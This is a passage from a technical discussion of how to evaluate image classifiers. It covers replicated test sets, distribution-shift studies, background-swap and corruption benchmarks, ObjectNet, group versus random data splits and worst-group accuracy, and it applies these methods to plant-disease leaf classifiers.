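| Method, trained on MNIST | Error on the usual 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four models from an online MNIST challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
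| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Fully connected network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |

Every method did worse on the lost digits, but by less than half a percentage point. The reconstruction does not explain the drop, since LeNet-5's error on reconstructed versions of the usual 10,000 digits was 0.81%. Repeated use of the test set may not fully explain it either. The nearest-neighbour method has hardly anything to tune, yet its error also rose slightly, though within the margin of error. The lost digits may be a little harder than the usual ones, half of which are very clean digits written by 48 Census employees.

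Only two neighbouring pairs changed places in the ranking of the ten methods for which Yadav and Bottou give separate figures. VGG-11 fell behind ResNet-18, and LeNet-5 fell behind one of the other challenge models. In both pairs, the methods' scores had differed by four pictures on the usual test set. A developer could safely have relied on the larger gaps to tell which method was better.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The models' ranking changed little, and none of the 15 models that Recht and colleagues single out moved more than three places.

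If designers had been fitting their networks to the old test pictures, the later networks, which are the product of more tuning, should have gained less on the new pictures. They gained more. On CIFAR-10 the scores roughly followed:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

Each extra point on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. This makes repeated use of the old test an unlikely cause of the drop, though it could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

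Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked online workers whether each picture showed its class, and they built three test sets that differed in how many workers said yes. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set whose level of agreement was closest to ImageNet's, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the most agreement. All the pictures in both sets had correct labels.

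Later researchers have explained more of the ImageNet drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that Engstrom and others traced all but about 3.6 points of it to a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues matched the pictures. Anzaku and colleagues themselves blame pictures with several valid labels, citing an estimate that these make up 34.4% of the new set and 30.0% of the original. With the 10-point penalty that Tsipras and colleagues found, the extra pictures would lower accuracy by only about half a point, so the sets would have to differ more than that estimate shows for this explanation to work.

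### Why harder pictures widen the gaps

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why small gaps near the ceiling grow on harder pictures. Each classifier has a skill, each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, then:

accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. The inverse of Φ converts an accuracy to the probit scale. If a new test is harder on average but has the same spread of difficulty, every classifier's probit falls by the same amount, so the gap between two classifiers stays the same in probits, though it may grow considerably in percentage points.

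Ho-Lam and Nguyen's results fit this model closely. The gap between MobileNetV2 and TinyCNN is 0.54 probits on PlantVillage and 0.56 on PlantDoc. The margin of error is about 0.3, so such a close match is partly luck. A constant difference in skill would also produce a 15-point gap on a much harder test, so the gap doesn't show that TinyCNN relied more on shortcuts than MobileNetV2 did.

### When the order holds under larger shifts

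Field photographs differ from PlantVillage far more than Recht and colleagues' new pictures differ from ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether classifiers still rank in the same order after larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out pictures from its training source with its accuracy on pictures from a different source.

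On a probit-scale plot of accuracy on new pictures against ordinary test accuracy, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet pictures of the same classes, CIFAR-10 test accuracy explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the ImageNet pictures. The linear relationship also held for satellite pictures from later years. More training data or longer training moved a model along the same line. In such cases, the classifier with the highest ordinary test score is also the best one for the new pictures.

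Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the other networks on photographs of wild animals, but not on the satellite pictures. MobileNetV2 and TinyCNN could therefore lie on different lines too, and testing one network of each kind on two test sets can't show whether they do.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour detection. Networks that scored 95% on images from the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, much as photo sessions differ in a leaf collection.

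Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that better scores on the familiar source can even go with worse scores on the new one. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17, retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, and tested every version. Within nearly every network, versions with slightly higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern was much clearer with a training method that forces the versions to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass versions of all ten networks in one chart, which may be why earlier studies had missed it.

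They found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five other datasets, including waterbirds, a standard test of reliance on backgrounds. An extreme case shows why. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the familiar pictures, and the new pictures swap the backgrounds, then a network that relies more on the ground will do better on the familiar pictures and worse on the new ones.

Even with a misleading cue, networks that do better on familiar images can still do better on new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured MNIST digits so that the colour helped to predict whether a digit was below five, then weakened that link in the new test data. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the familiar digits still did better on the new ones. When many were wrong and the networks had memorised them, the relation reversed.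 More than 400 networks trained on satellite pictures behaved similarly, and stopping training before they had memorised the wrong labels kept the relation positive. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped, rather than linear, relation between the two accuracies in data with misleading cues.

These results support trusting large gaps between leaf classifiers on PlantVillage more than small ones, and only for pictures of a similar kind. Ho-Lam and Nguyen's six early versions of the distilled TinyCNN show that small gaps may mean little. The version with the highest PlantVillage test score, 97.86%, got 33 of the 252 PlantDoc pictures right. Another version scored 97.14% on PlantVillage and got 35 right, while one with 97.54% got only 21. With so few correct answers, much of this variation is noise, but the PlantVillage scores were no help in choosing between the six. CoOp and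 KgCoOp, two ways of adapting CLIP, are a stronger example because CoOp scored much higher than KgCoOp on PlantVillage but lower on PlantDoc.

### Wear, headroom and coverage

People may distrust an old benchmark because researchers have used it too often, because its scores are too close to the maximum, or because its pictures cover too few conditions. These problems need different remedies.

Repeated use of the same test pictures makes scores higher than classifiers would get on new pictures from the same source. On MNIST, this accounts for less than half a point after 25 years, and testing on new pictures from the same source would remove it. Keeping the test pictures secret can prevent this inflation, but classifiers can still score near the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to saturation, although only four of their 60 benchmarks had one.

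When two classifiers both score near 100%, they make too few errors to show which is better, even if each score is accurate. Adding test pictures helps only slowly. If MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 shared no errors and kept their present error rates, a developer would need about 17,000 PlantVillage test pictures, twice as many as now, before the expected lead became statistically significant in the paired test. Fewer pictures are needed if they are harder, because the classifiers disagree on more of them.

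Judging by the cross-dataset tests, poor coverage is the largest of the three problems for PlantVillage. Adding headroom does not necessarily improve coverage. A new set of leaves with faint, early symptoms would separate classifiers better, but if the photographers used the same camera and grey sheets, we still could not use the scores to estimate accuracy in a field.

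## Tests that change the background, viewpoint or image quality on purpose

Cross-dataset tests leave many possible causes for a drop in accuracy. A tester can narrow them down by keeping the object the same and changing only one thing. For the background:

dependence on the background = accuracy with a familiar kind of background − accuracy with an unfamiliar kind

Unlike in most blank-region tests, the tester takes a finished classifier, gives it the whole object and checks whether its answers change.

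It is hard to change only one thing in a picture. An object cut out of one picture and pasted into another has rough edges and the wrong shadows, and these flaws may cause a classifier to fail. The tester therefore needs a second set of pictures with the same flaws but a familiar background.

### Pasting objects onto other backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures in each. ImageNet's annotators had already drawn rectangles around many of the objects. Xiao and colleagues used a program called GrabCut to trace each object's outline, then pasted the cut-out onto a background from another picture. They made backgrounds without objects by repeating the largest strip outside the rectangle until it filled the frame.

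They made one version with backgrounds from the same class, so that a bird appeared where another bird had been, and one with backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the difference between them is a fairer measure than a comparison with the original pictures:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

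| Network | Original pictures | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Gap (points) | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 (small), trained on ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 43.6% |

Both ResNet-50s lost about 20 points of accuracy between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, so without the same-class control they would seem equally dependent on backgrounds. The class of the background accounted for 14.3 of the 20.7 points lost by the network trained on the nine classes, but only 6.0 of the 19.9 lost by the one trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet network lost the rest even when the new background came from the right class.

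The gap of 6.0 may be too low, though. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so swapping backgrounds within it can move a duck from a pond to a branch. If the network had learned to associate ducks with water, it would lose accuracy on the same-class version too, and the gap would not include that loss.

More accurate ImageNet networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but misleading backgrounds also reduced their accuracy less. From MobileNetV3 to the most accurate network compared, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 15.7% to 20.6% (guessing would get 11.1%), while the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points. A high score on a blank-region test therefore doesn't mean that a classifier will fail when the background changes.

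Xiao and colleagues nearly closed the gap by training a ResNet-50 on pictures with objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that the background carried no information about the class. On random-class backgrounds, it scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on the original pictures, and it got only about 15% on backgrounds alone. It did somewhat worse on the original pictures, where the background helps. None of the other methods they tried worked nearly as well. Using finer classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and quadrupling the number of training pictures made hardly any difference, which fits Noyan's doubts about collecting more pictures of the same kind.

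They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The network is therefore easy to mislead on purpose, but a user will rarely encounter the worst of several thousand backgrounds, so the gap is a better guide to ordinary use.

Some cut-outs kept a little of their old background, although the team removed the worst test pictures by hand. The filled-in area could also reveal the object's size, which may be why a network trained only on objects against black got about 23% of the "background only" pictures right.

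### Household objects at assigned angles

A pasted object still shows the side that the photographer chose, so varying the viewpoint requires new photographs or three-dimensional models. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their homes. Software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations for each photograph. An animated box on the worker's phone turned to the required position, and the worker lined the object up with it. The team collected 95,824 photographs and discarded about 48% of them, often because workers had photographed a picture on a screen. That left 50,000 photographs in 313 classes. ImageNet contains 113 of these classes, so researchers can use them to test ImageNet-trained networks without further training.

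Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right, while seven people averaged about 95% in a preliminary check.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to randomising the room, camera angle and rotation. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy across classes at each rank. The average was 15 points higher for the best rooms than for the worst. The difference was also 15 points for camera angle, and 20 for rotation.

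This calculation exaggerates the effects. The shared classes have about 164 pictures each, or 41 per room. If room and camera angle made no difference and accuracy were always 29%, chance alone would put the best of four rooms nearly 15 points above the worst, and the best of three camera angles about 10 points above the worst. The real gaps from chance are probably a little smaller, because accuracy varies a lot between classes, but they could still account for most of the reported effect of the room. Ranking the rooms on half of the pictures and measuring the difference on the other half would remove this problem.

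A second experiment gives better evidence that ObjectNet is hard for more than superficial reasons. The team retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of ObjectNet's photographs. Training on eight photographs per class raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight per class had typically added about 37 percentage points. If ObjectNet differed only in style, a few examples should have helped more.

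Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, objected that the networks had to find the labelled object as well as recognise it. An ImageNet picture usually shows one object close up, but an ObjectNet photograph may show a spoon on a crowded kitchen counter. A network that recognised a mug beside the spoon and answered "mug" would be marked wrong. Borji drew rectangles around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran the networks on only the areas inside them.

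Accuracy on the cropped pictures was 10 to 15 points above the published figures. When Borji ran the full and cropped pictures through the same code, which is the fairer comparison, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. On bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. But even adding 25 points to the best published result would not have closed the gap with ImageNet. Cropping removes other objects, removes background and enlarges the object, so Borji's result doesn't show which of these matters most. It does show that the gap of 40 to 45 points is due to more than rotation, viewpoint and type of room.

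Newer models do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a model trained on unlabeled images and compares it with other large models. For each model, the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the model's output for ImageNet images.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ObjectNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 89.3% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
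| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 24.1 |

The first three are only 9 to 11 points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, but the gap has mostly closed since 2019, when it showed no sign of shrinking. Part of the gain may come from larger input pictures, which were about 450 to 510 pixels a side for these models, compared with 224 in Borji's corruption tests. The extra detail helps when the object takes up little of the frame.

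### Blur, noise and other corruptions

Changing the image quality takes much less work, because a program can do it to any picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It contains 75 altered versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, one for each of 15 corruptions at five strengths. The corruptions include grainy noise, motion blur, artificial snow and fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression.

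An accurate network will usually make fewer errors on corrupted pictures too, even if corruption harms it as much as any other network. One way to separate the two is to measure how much the error rate rises, relative to AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012:

relative corruption error = (error on corrupted pictures − error on clean pictures) ÷ (the same difference for AlexNet)

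Suppose that when pictures are corrupted, AlexNet's error rate rises from 44% to 84%, and a newer network's from 24% to 64%. The newer network is still 20 points more accurate on corrupted pictures, but both error rates rose by 40 points, so its relative corruption error (its rise divided by AlexNet's) is 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern, with the relative measure hardly changing from AlexNet to ResNet.

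Networks have improved since then, though unevenly. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports these accuracies:

| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Motion blur | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 56.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 73.5% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| CLIP | 68.3% | 44.1% | 38.6% | 38.2% |

DINOv2 was only about 4 points ahead of ResNet-50 on clean pictures but 17 to 23 points ahead on corrupted ones. In the *DINOv3* comparison, the newest model also had the lowest ImageNet-C error, at 19.6. Progress is less clear for smaller changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models' outputs were generally not robust and that the edits lowered accuracy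 on tasks that used those outputs.

Comparing corruption scores from different studies is risky. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP has an accuracy of 14.4% on shot noise, while the table gives 44.1%. The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP or different strengths of noise. Researchers also define the error score differently. *ODF-Net* (2026) states that its plain error rates can't be compared with rates divided by AlexNet's.

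The strongest corruptions may also destroy the object in the image, which is why *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest level. An error at that level may therefore be weak evidence about the classifier. An average over all 15 corruptions can also mislead, because most users will encounter only a few of them. A grower's phone, for example, often produces motion blur but rarely random white and black pixels.

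*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who make the opposite complaint, that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because the classifier has no prior knowledge of a corruption, even one it has met many times. For example, a camera with a dirty lens blurs every picture in much the same way, so a developer could adapt the classifier to that blur.

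### Finding the strength at which a classifier fails

Real snow can be a dusting or a thick layer that hides most of the object. Photographing the same object under both is slow, and ImageNet-C's artificial snow doesn't look very real. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to make realistic pictures in which a change such as snow increases step by step.

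For each class and each change, they trained a small set of extra weights that moves the generator from, say, "dog" towards "dog in heavy snow". They then added these weights at different strengths:

generator's weights = original weights + strength × extra weights

The random starting point is fixed and the extra weights are switched off during the first quarter of the process, so the dog keeps roughly the same shape and position while the snow builds up. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, of which six are weather or dust and eight are styles, such as cartoons or paintings. Each change has five strengths plus an unaltered version, which gives 192,168 pictures in total.

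For each unaltered picture, the researchers could then look for a failure point:

failure point = the lowest strength at which the classifier gives a wrong answer

Among more than 40 classifiers, failures increased gradually as snow got heavier, but many occurred at about the same strength (1.5) when images were made more like cartoons. One possible reason is that ImageNet has a class called "comic book", so a classifier may give that label to a dog that looks enough like a cartoon. The ranking of classifiers could also change with the strength of the alteration. On pictures that looked slightly like paintings, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the others, but on strongly altered ones it lost more. Neither an average over all strengths nor a test at a single strength would show this change.

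Generating pictures can introduce errors, since a strong change can erase the object, and the classifier is then right to give another answer. The team filtered the pictures with two other networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and people who checked the remaining pictures found that about 1% didn't show their class. On a hand-labelled sample, the filter removed 88% of the bad pictures but also 12% of the good ones. If the good ones it removed were harder than average, the benchmark makes classifiers look slightly too robust.

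The generator may also change more than it is meant to. If its training pictures of dogs in snow mostly showed huskies, turning up the snow could make a poodle look more like a husky. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended change. They also compared their weather pictures with real photographs from the OOD-CV collection. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then fell, with fog reducing it the most. It was still higher than on the real photographs. The researchers think the real photographs were also smaller, noisier or otherwise worse, but the comparison can't rule out that generated weather is simply easier for the classifier.

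### Whether robustness to artificial changes carries over

The main objection to corruption tests is that a classifier can become more accurate on images with artificial noise without becoming more accurate on new photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this with 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included artificial changes, such as blur, and unaltered photographs from new sources, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues made.

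They first removed the advantage that a model gets from being accurate in general. Among ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They therefore defined:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary test score

A model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on new pictures exceeds what is usual for models with the same ImageNet accuracy. If models with 80% on ImageNet usually got 68% on the new pictures, one that got 71% would have an effective robustness of 3 points. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Training on much larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several kinds of new photograph, but it added at most about 2 points on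 ImageNetV2, and some models trained on huge datasets gained nothing.

ImageNetV2's pictures are not especially blurred or noisy, so a method that helps with blur has no obvious reason to help on them. Taori and colleagues found that such methods helped more on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter training pictures artificially, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness there. So the result depends on how closely the artificial change matches the natural one.

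More recently, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion for street scenes. They took networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, and compared each network's performance on artificially corrupted pictures with its performance on real photographs taken at night or in bad weather.

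| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial snow was a good predictor, but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog less well than artificial frost did. The low figure for brightness is unsurprising, since that corruption lightens pictures and night darkens them.

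Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute overall. But they correlated raw performance, and a better network tends to do better on everything, so their correlation of 0.76 could be high even if robustness to corruptions had no separate effect. Taori and colleagues' measure excludes that possibility. Agnihotri and colleagues' result supports using corruptions to choose between existing networks, but it doesn't show that training a network to withstand corruptions will make it better in real fog.

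In the *DINOv3* comparison, DINOv2 had a lower error than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C (24.1 against 30.0) but was 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet. Their ImageNet scores differ by less than 2 points, so general accuracy probably explains little of this. A developer who cared about unusual viewpoints would have chosen the wrong model by comparing errors on corrupted images. On the other hand, when Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on their generated pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by more than 10%. Eight of their 14 changes are styles much like those in ImageNet-R, so here again the artificial change resembles the real one.

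Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four classifiers trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool them. They generated 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures where it was one of the two.

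The four classifiers had to average 50%, however good they were, because whenever two classifiers give different answers and a person must pick one of them, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. The figures do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training against tiny changes evidently didn't teach them to draw the line between classes where people do, at least on pictures chosen to be difficult for such classifiers.

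### Swapping the backgrounds in PlantVillage

A developer could run Xiao and colleagues' test on PlantVillage without taking any new photographs. The public version of the dataset already includes the leaves with their backgrounds removed, and Noyan obtained the backgrounds by subtracting these leaves from the originals. The developer would fill the leaf-shaped hole in each sheet by repeating a strip of it, then paste every test leaf onto two sheets:

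1. a sheet from another picture of the same class, showing a different leaf
2. a sheet from a picture of another class.

The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of sheet. Even a small gap would be measurable with Ho-Lam and Nguyen's 8,146 test pictures, because each leaf appears in both versions. Suppose the classifier got 100 leaves right only on the familiar kind of sheet and 40 right only on the other. The gap would be 0.7 points, but the lead of 60 leaves would be three times the 20 needed in the paired test (1.7 × √140).

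A large gap would show that the classifier uses the sheet, and would be more direct evidence than the score from Noyan's eight border pixels. The developer could then retrain on leaves pasted onto sheets from random classes, which should make the sheet useless as a cue.

A third version could place the leaves on field scenes. *Data Augmentation for Leaf Segmentation and Counting Tasks in Rosette Plants* (2019) describes a program that made training pictures in a similar way, by scattering cut-out avocado leaves over 24 photographs of farmland, with 10 to 40 leaves in each. A drop in accuracy on such pictures would be harder to interpret, because the field scene replaces the sheet and also adds other leaves and stems that make the leaf harder to find.

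A small gap would not clear the classifier of using capture bias, because a cut-out leaf keeps the light of its own session. Suppose the photographers took all the pictures of one disease in the evening:

- before the swap: leaf in evening light, sheet in evening light
- after the swap: leaf in evening light, sheet in midday light.

A classifier that recognises the session from the leaf's colour, the focus or the sensor noise would give the same answer both times. Its gap would be zero, even though it had learned nothing about the disease.

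Even a classifier that judges the light from the whole picture might pass the test. Suppose that pictures of disease B are 10 brightness levels lighter than pictures of disease A because they were taken in a different session, and that the classifier answers B when a picture is more than 5 levels lighter than is usual for A. Pasting a leaf with disease A onto a sheet from B lightens only the sheet. If the leaf fills 60% of the frame, the whole picture becomes 0.4 × 10 = 4 levels lighter, and the answer stays A. If the leaf fills 40%, the picture becomes 6 levels lighter, and the answer changes to B. The size of the gap would therefore depend on the size of the leaves.

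Retraining on random sheets would not solve this problem and could make it worse. Once the sheet no longer predicts the class, the light on the leaf may be the easiest cue left. The network would then pass every background test but still misclassify a leaf photographed at another time of day.

To test whether the classifier relies on the light in each photo session, the developer could also change the leaf's colour. If the photographers used the same grey paper for two diseases, the difference in the paper's colour between the two sets of photos would give an estimate of the difference in light. Shifting the colours of a leaf with disease A by that amount would show roughly how it would have looked in B's session, without changing its spots or holes. If many answers changed to B, the classifier must have been relying on the light. But if the paper differed between sessions, the correction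 would be wrong, and a large shift could turn a healthy green into the yellow of a diseased leaf. The correction also leaves focus and noise unchanged, so a classifier could pass this test too and still be recognising the session.

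## Tests built from the conditions of use

Altered pictures help a developer find out why a classifier fails, but they don't show how often it will be right for a grower. To estimate that, the developer needs a sample of the pictures that growers will take. Photographs from the web, such as PlantDoc's, are not such a sample.

### From the intended use to a sample

The developer starts by describing the intended use precisely enough that two people would agree on which pictures it covers. For example, tomato growers in one district might photograph leaves on the plant with their own phones, from June to September, to find out which of four diseases a leaf has, if any. "Tomato disease recognition" would be too vague, because it leaves open whether greenhouse plants and stems count.

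The developer next lists what varies from one picture to another in that use, which here would include the farm, the variety, the plant, the phone, the person holding it, the time of day and the stage of the disease. The developer then samples across all of these, ideally by choosing farms at random, then plants at random on each farm, and letting the growers take the pictures. A developer who picked the plants would probably favour clear symptoms. Labels from a laboratory test also help, since an expert looking at a blurred photograph may make the same mistake as the classifier.

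Removing bad pictures after collecting them changes what the test measures. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) describe taking 4,981 photographs of household and hospital waste from Bangladesh and removing 821 of them (16.5%), mostly because they were blurred, too dark or showed the wrong item. Removing such pictures is sensible for a training set, but users take blurred pictures too. If a classifier got 98% of the remaining pictures right and only half of the removed ones, its accuracy on all of them would be about 90%.

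Finally, the developer has to keep related pictures together when dividing them into training and test sets.

### Splitting by group

In a random split, the developer assigns each picture to the training or test set separately. A group split keeps all the pictures of one tree, patient or farm in the same set, so that near-duplicates of the training pictures don't end up in the test set.

Côté (2026), in *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images*, compared a random split with a group split on the same 23,271 bark photographs, which show 998 trees from 20 species, or about 23 photographs per tree. Côté trained the same network with the same settings under both splits, each time using four fifths of the photographs for training and the rest for testing, until every photograph had been tested once. With the random split, practically every test photograph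 showed a tree that was also in the training set. Accuracy was 99.2% with the random split and 91.9% with the group split, so the error rate was about ten times as high on new trees.

A small part of the difference may instead come from the number of trees in the training set. With the random split, the network trained on pictures of all 998 trees, but with the group split it trained on only about 800. The greater variety could have made it slightly better at recognising new trees as well.

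The random split also made differences between methods look smaller. Côté cut each photograph into patches and combined the network's predictions for them. On new trees, this was 3 percentage points more accurate than classifying the whole photograph, but with the random split the gain was only 0.7 points because both methods were close to 100%.

The gap between the two splits varies a lot. Jahan and colleagues recorded which of 172 objects each picture shows, and their random split put pictures of 155 of these objects on both sides. They trained one network design, MobileNetV3-L, from random weights and from ImageNet weights. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* covers two collections of cervical cells, where many cells come from the same image or slide. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* covers patches cut from satellite scenes. The results of these two papers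 appear below with those of Côté and of Jahan and colleagues.

| Pictures | Group | Measure | Random split | Group split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | tree | accuracy | 99.2% | 91.9% |
| Waste, pretrained network | object | macro-F1 | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Waste, network trained from scratch | object | macro-F1 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| Cervical cells, SIPaKMeD | parent image | accuracy | 97.1% | 96.2% |
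| Cervical cells, CRIC | slide | accuracy | 90.5% | 78.4% |
| Satellite patches | scene | AUC | 0.913 | 0.903 |

In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), the random split gave the higher score in only 20 of 30 repetitions, so grouping made little difference there. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) reports a drop of 12 points on CRIC, but part of it may come from differences between slides in the cells they contain. The gap also depends on the network, even on the same pictures. In the waste results, the two versions of MobileNetV3-L were less than 2 points apart on the random split and more than 18 apart on new objects. We therefore can't correct a published random-split score by subtracting a standard amount.

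The training and test split supplied with a dataset may also be unreliable. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* reports that the training and test sets of one version of a widely used collection of eye scans overlapped by 92%, while the next version had no overlap.

Which pictures to keep together depends on what will be new when people use the classifier. Keeping each plant's pictures together is enough if the classifier will see new plants on farms it already knows, but whole farms have to stay together if it will see new farms. If the groups are too small, some of the problem remains. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) trained one program on sensor readings and another on the time each picture was taken. Keeping each series of pictures together lowered both programs' scores, but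 they stayed well above the score of a program that always gave the most common answer. Several series shared a date, so the programs could still have relied on the day. Keeping whole days together would prevent this, unless each disease was photographed on its own day.

Groups made only by searching for duplicates are often too small. *CropCop* (2026) describes a collection of plant pictures in which 3,233 pairs of duplicates had crossed an earlier split. After the clean-up, no known group crossed the new split. But the 109,107 remaining pictures form 109,090 groups, so almost every picture is a group of its own, and two different photographs of one plant could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

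### WILDS and the worst region

*WILDS* (Koh et al., 2021) presents ten datasets with realistic differences between training and test data, such as different hospitals, cameras, countries or years. One, FMoW, has satellite pictures of 62 kinds of building and land use. The training set has 76,863 pictures from 2002 to 2013, and the main test set has 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. A second test set covers the same years as the training set. Both test sets show only places absent from the training set, so the main difference between them is when the pictures were taken.

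Koh and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy in the region of the world where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = lowest accuracy in any group

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Average | Africa | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013 | 2002–2013 | 59.7% | 69.1% | 58.3% |
| 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | 53.0% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| half older, half 2013–2018 | 2016–2018 | 57.4% | – | 48.6% |

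Accuracy fell by 37 points in Africa, but average accuracy fell by less than 7 points because few of the pictures come from there. Testing on the older pictures would not have revealed this problem, since Africa was one of the two regions with the highest accuracy on them.

For the last row, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training pictures with recent ones, keeping the total the same. Every region then scored at least 48.6%, so accuracy in Africa must have risen by at least 16 points. Much of the drop therefore came from training on old pictures rather than from the difficulty of the newer African ones.

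WILDS can't show how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out some that had none.

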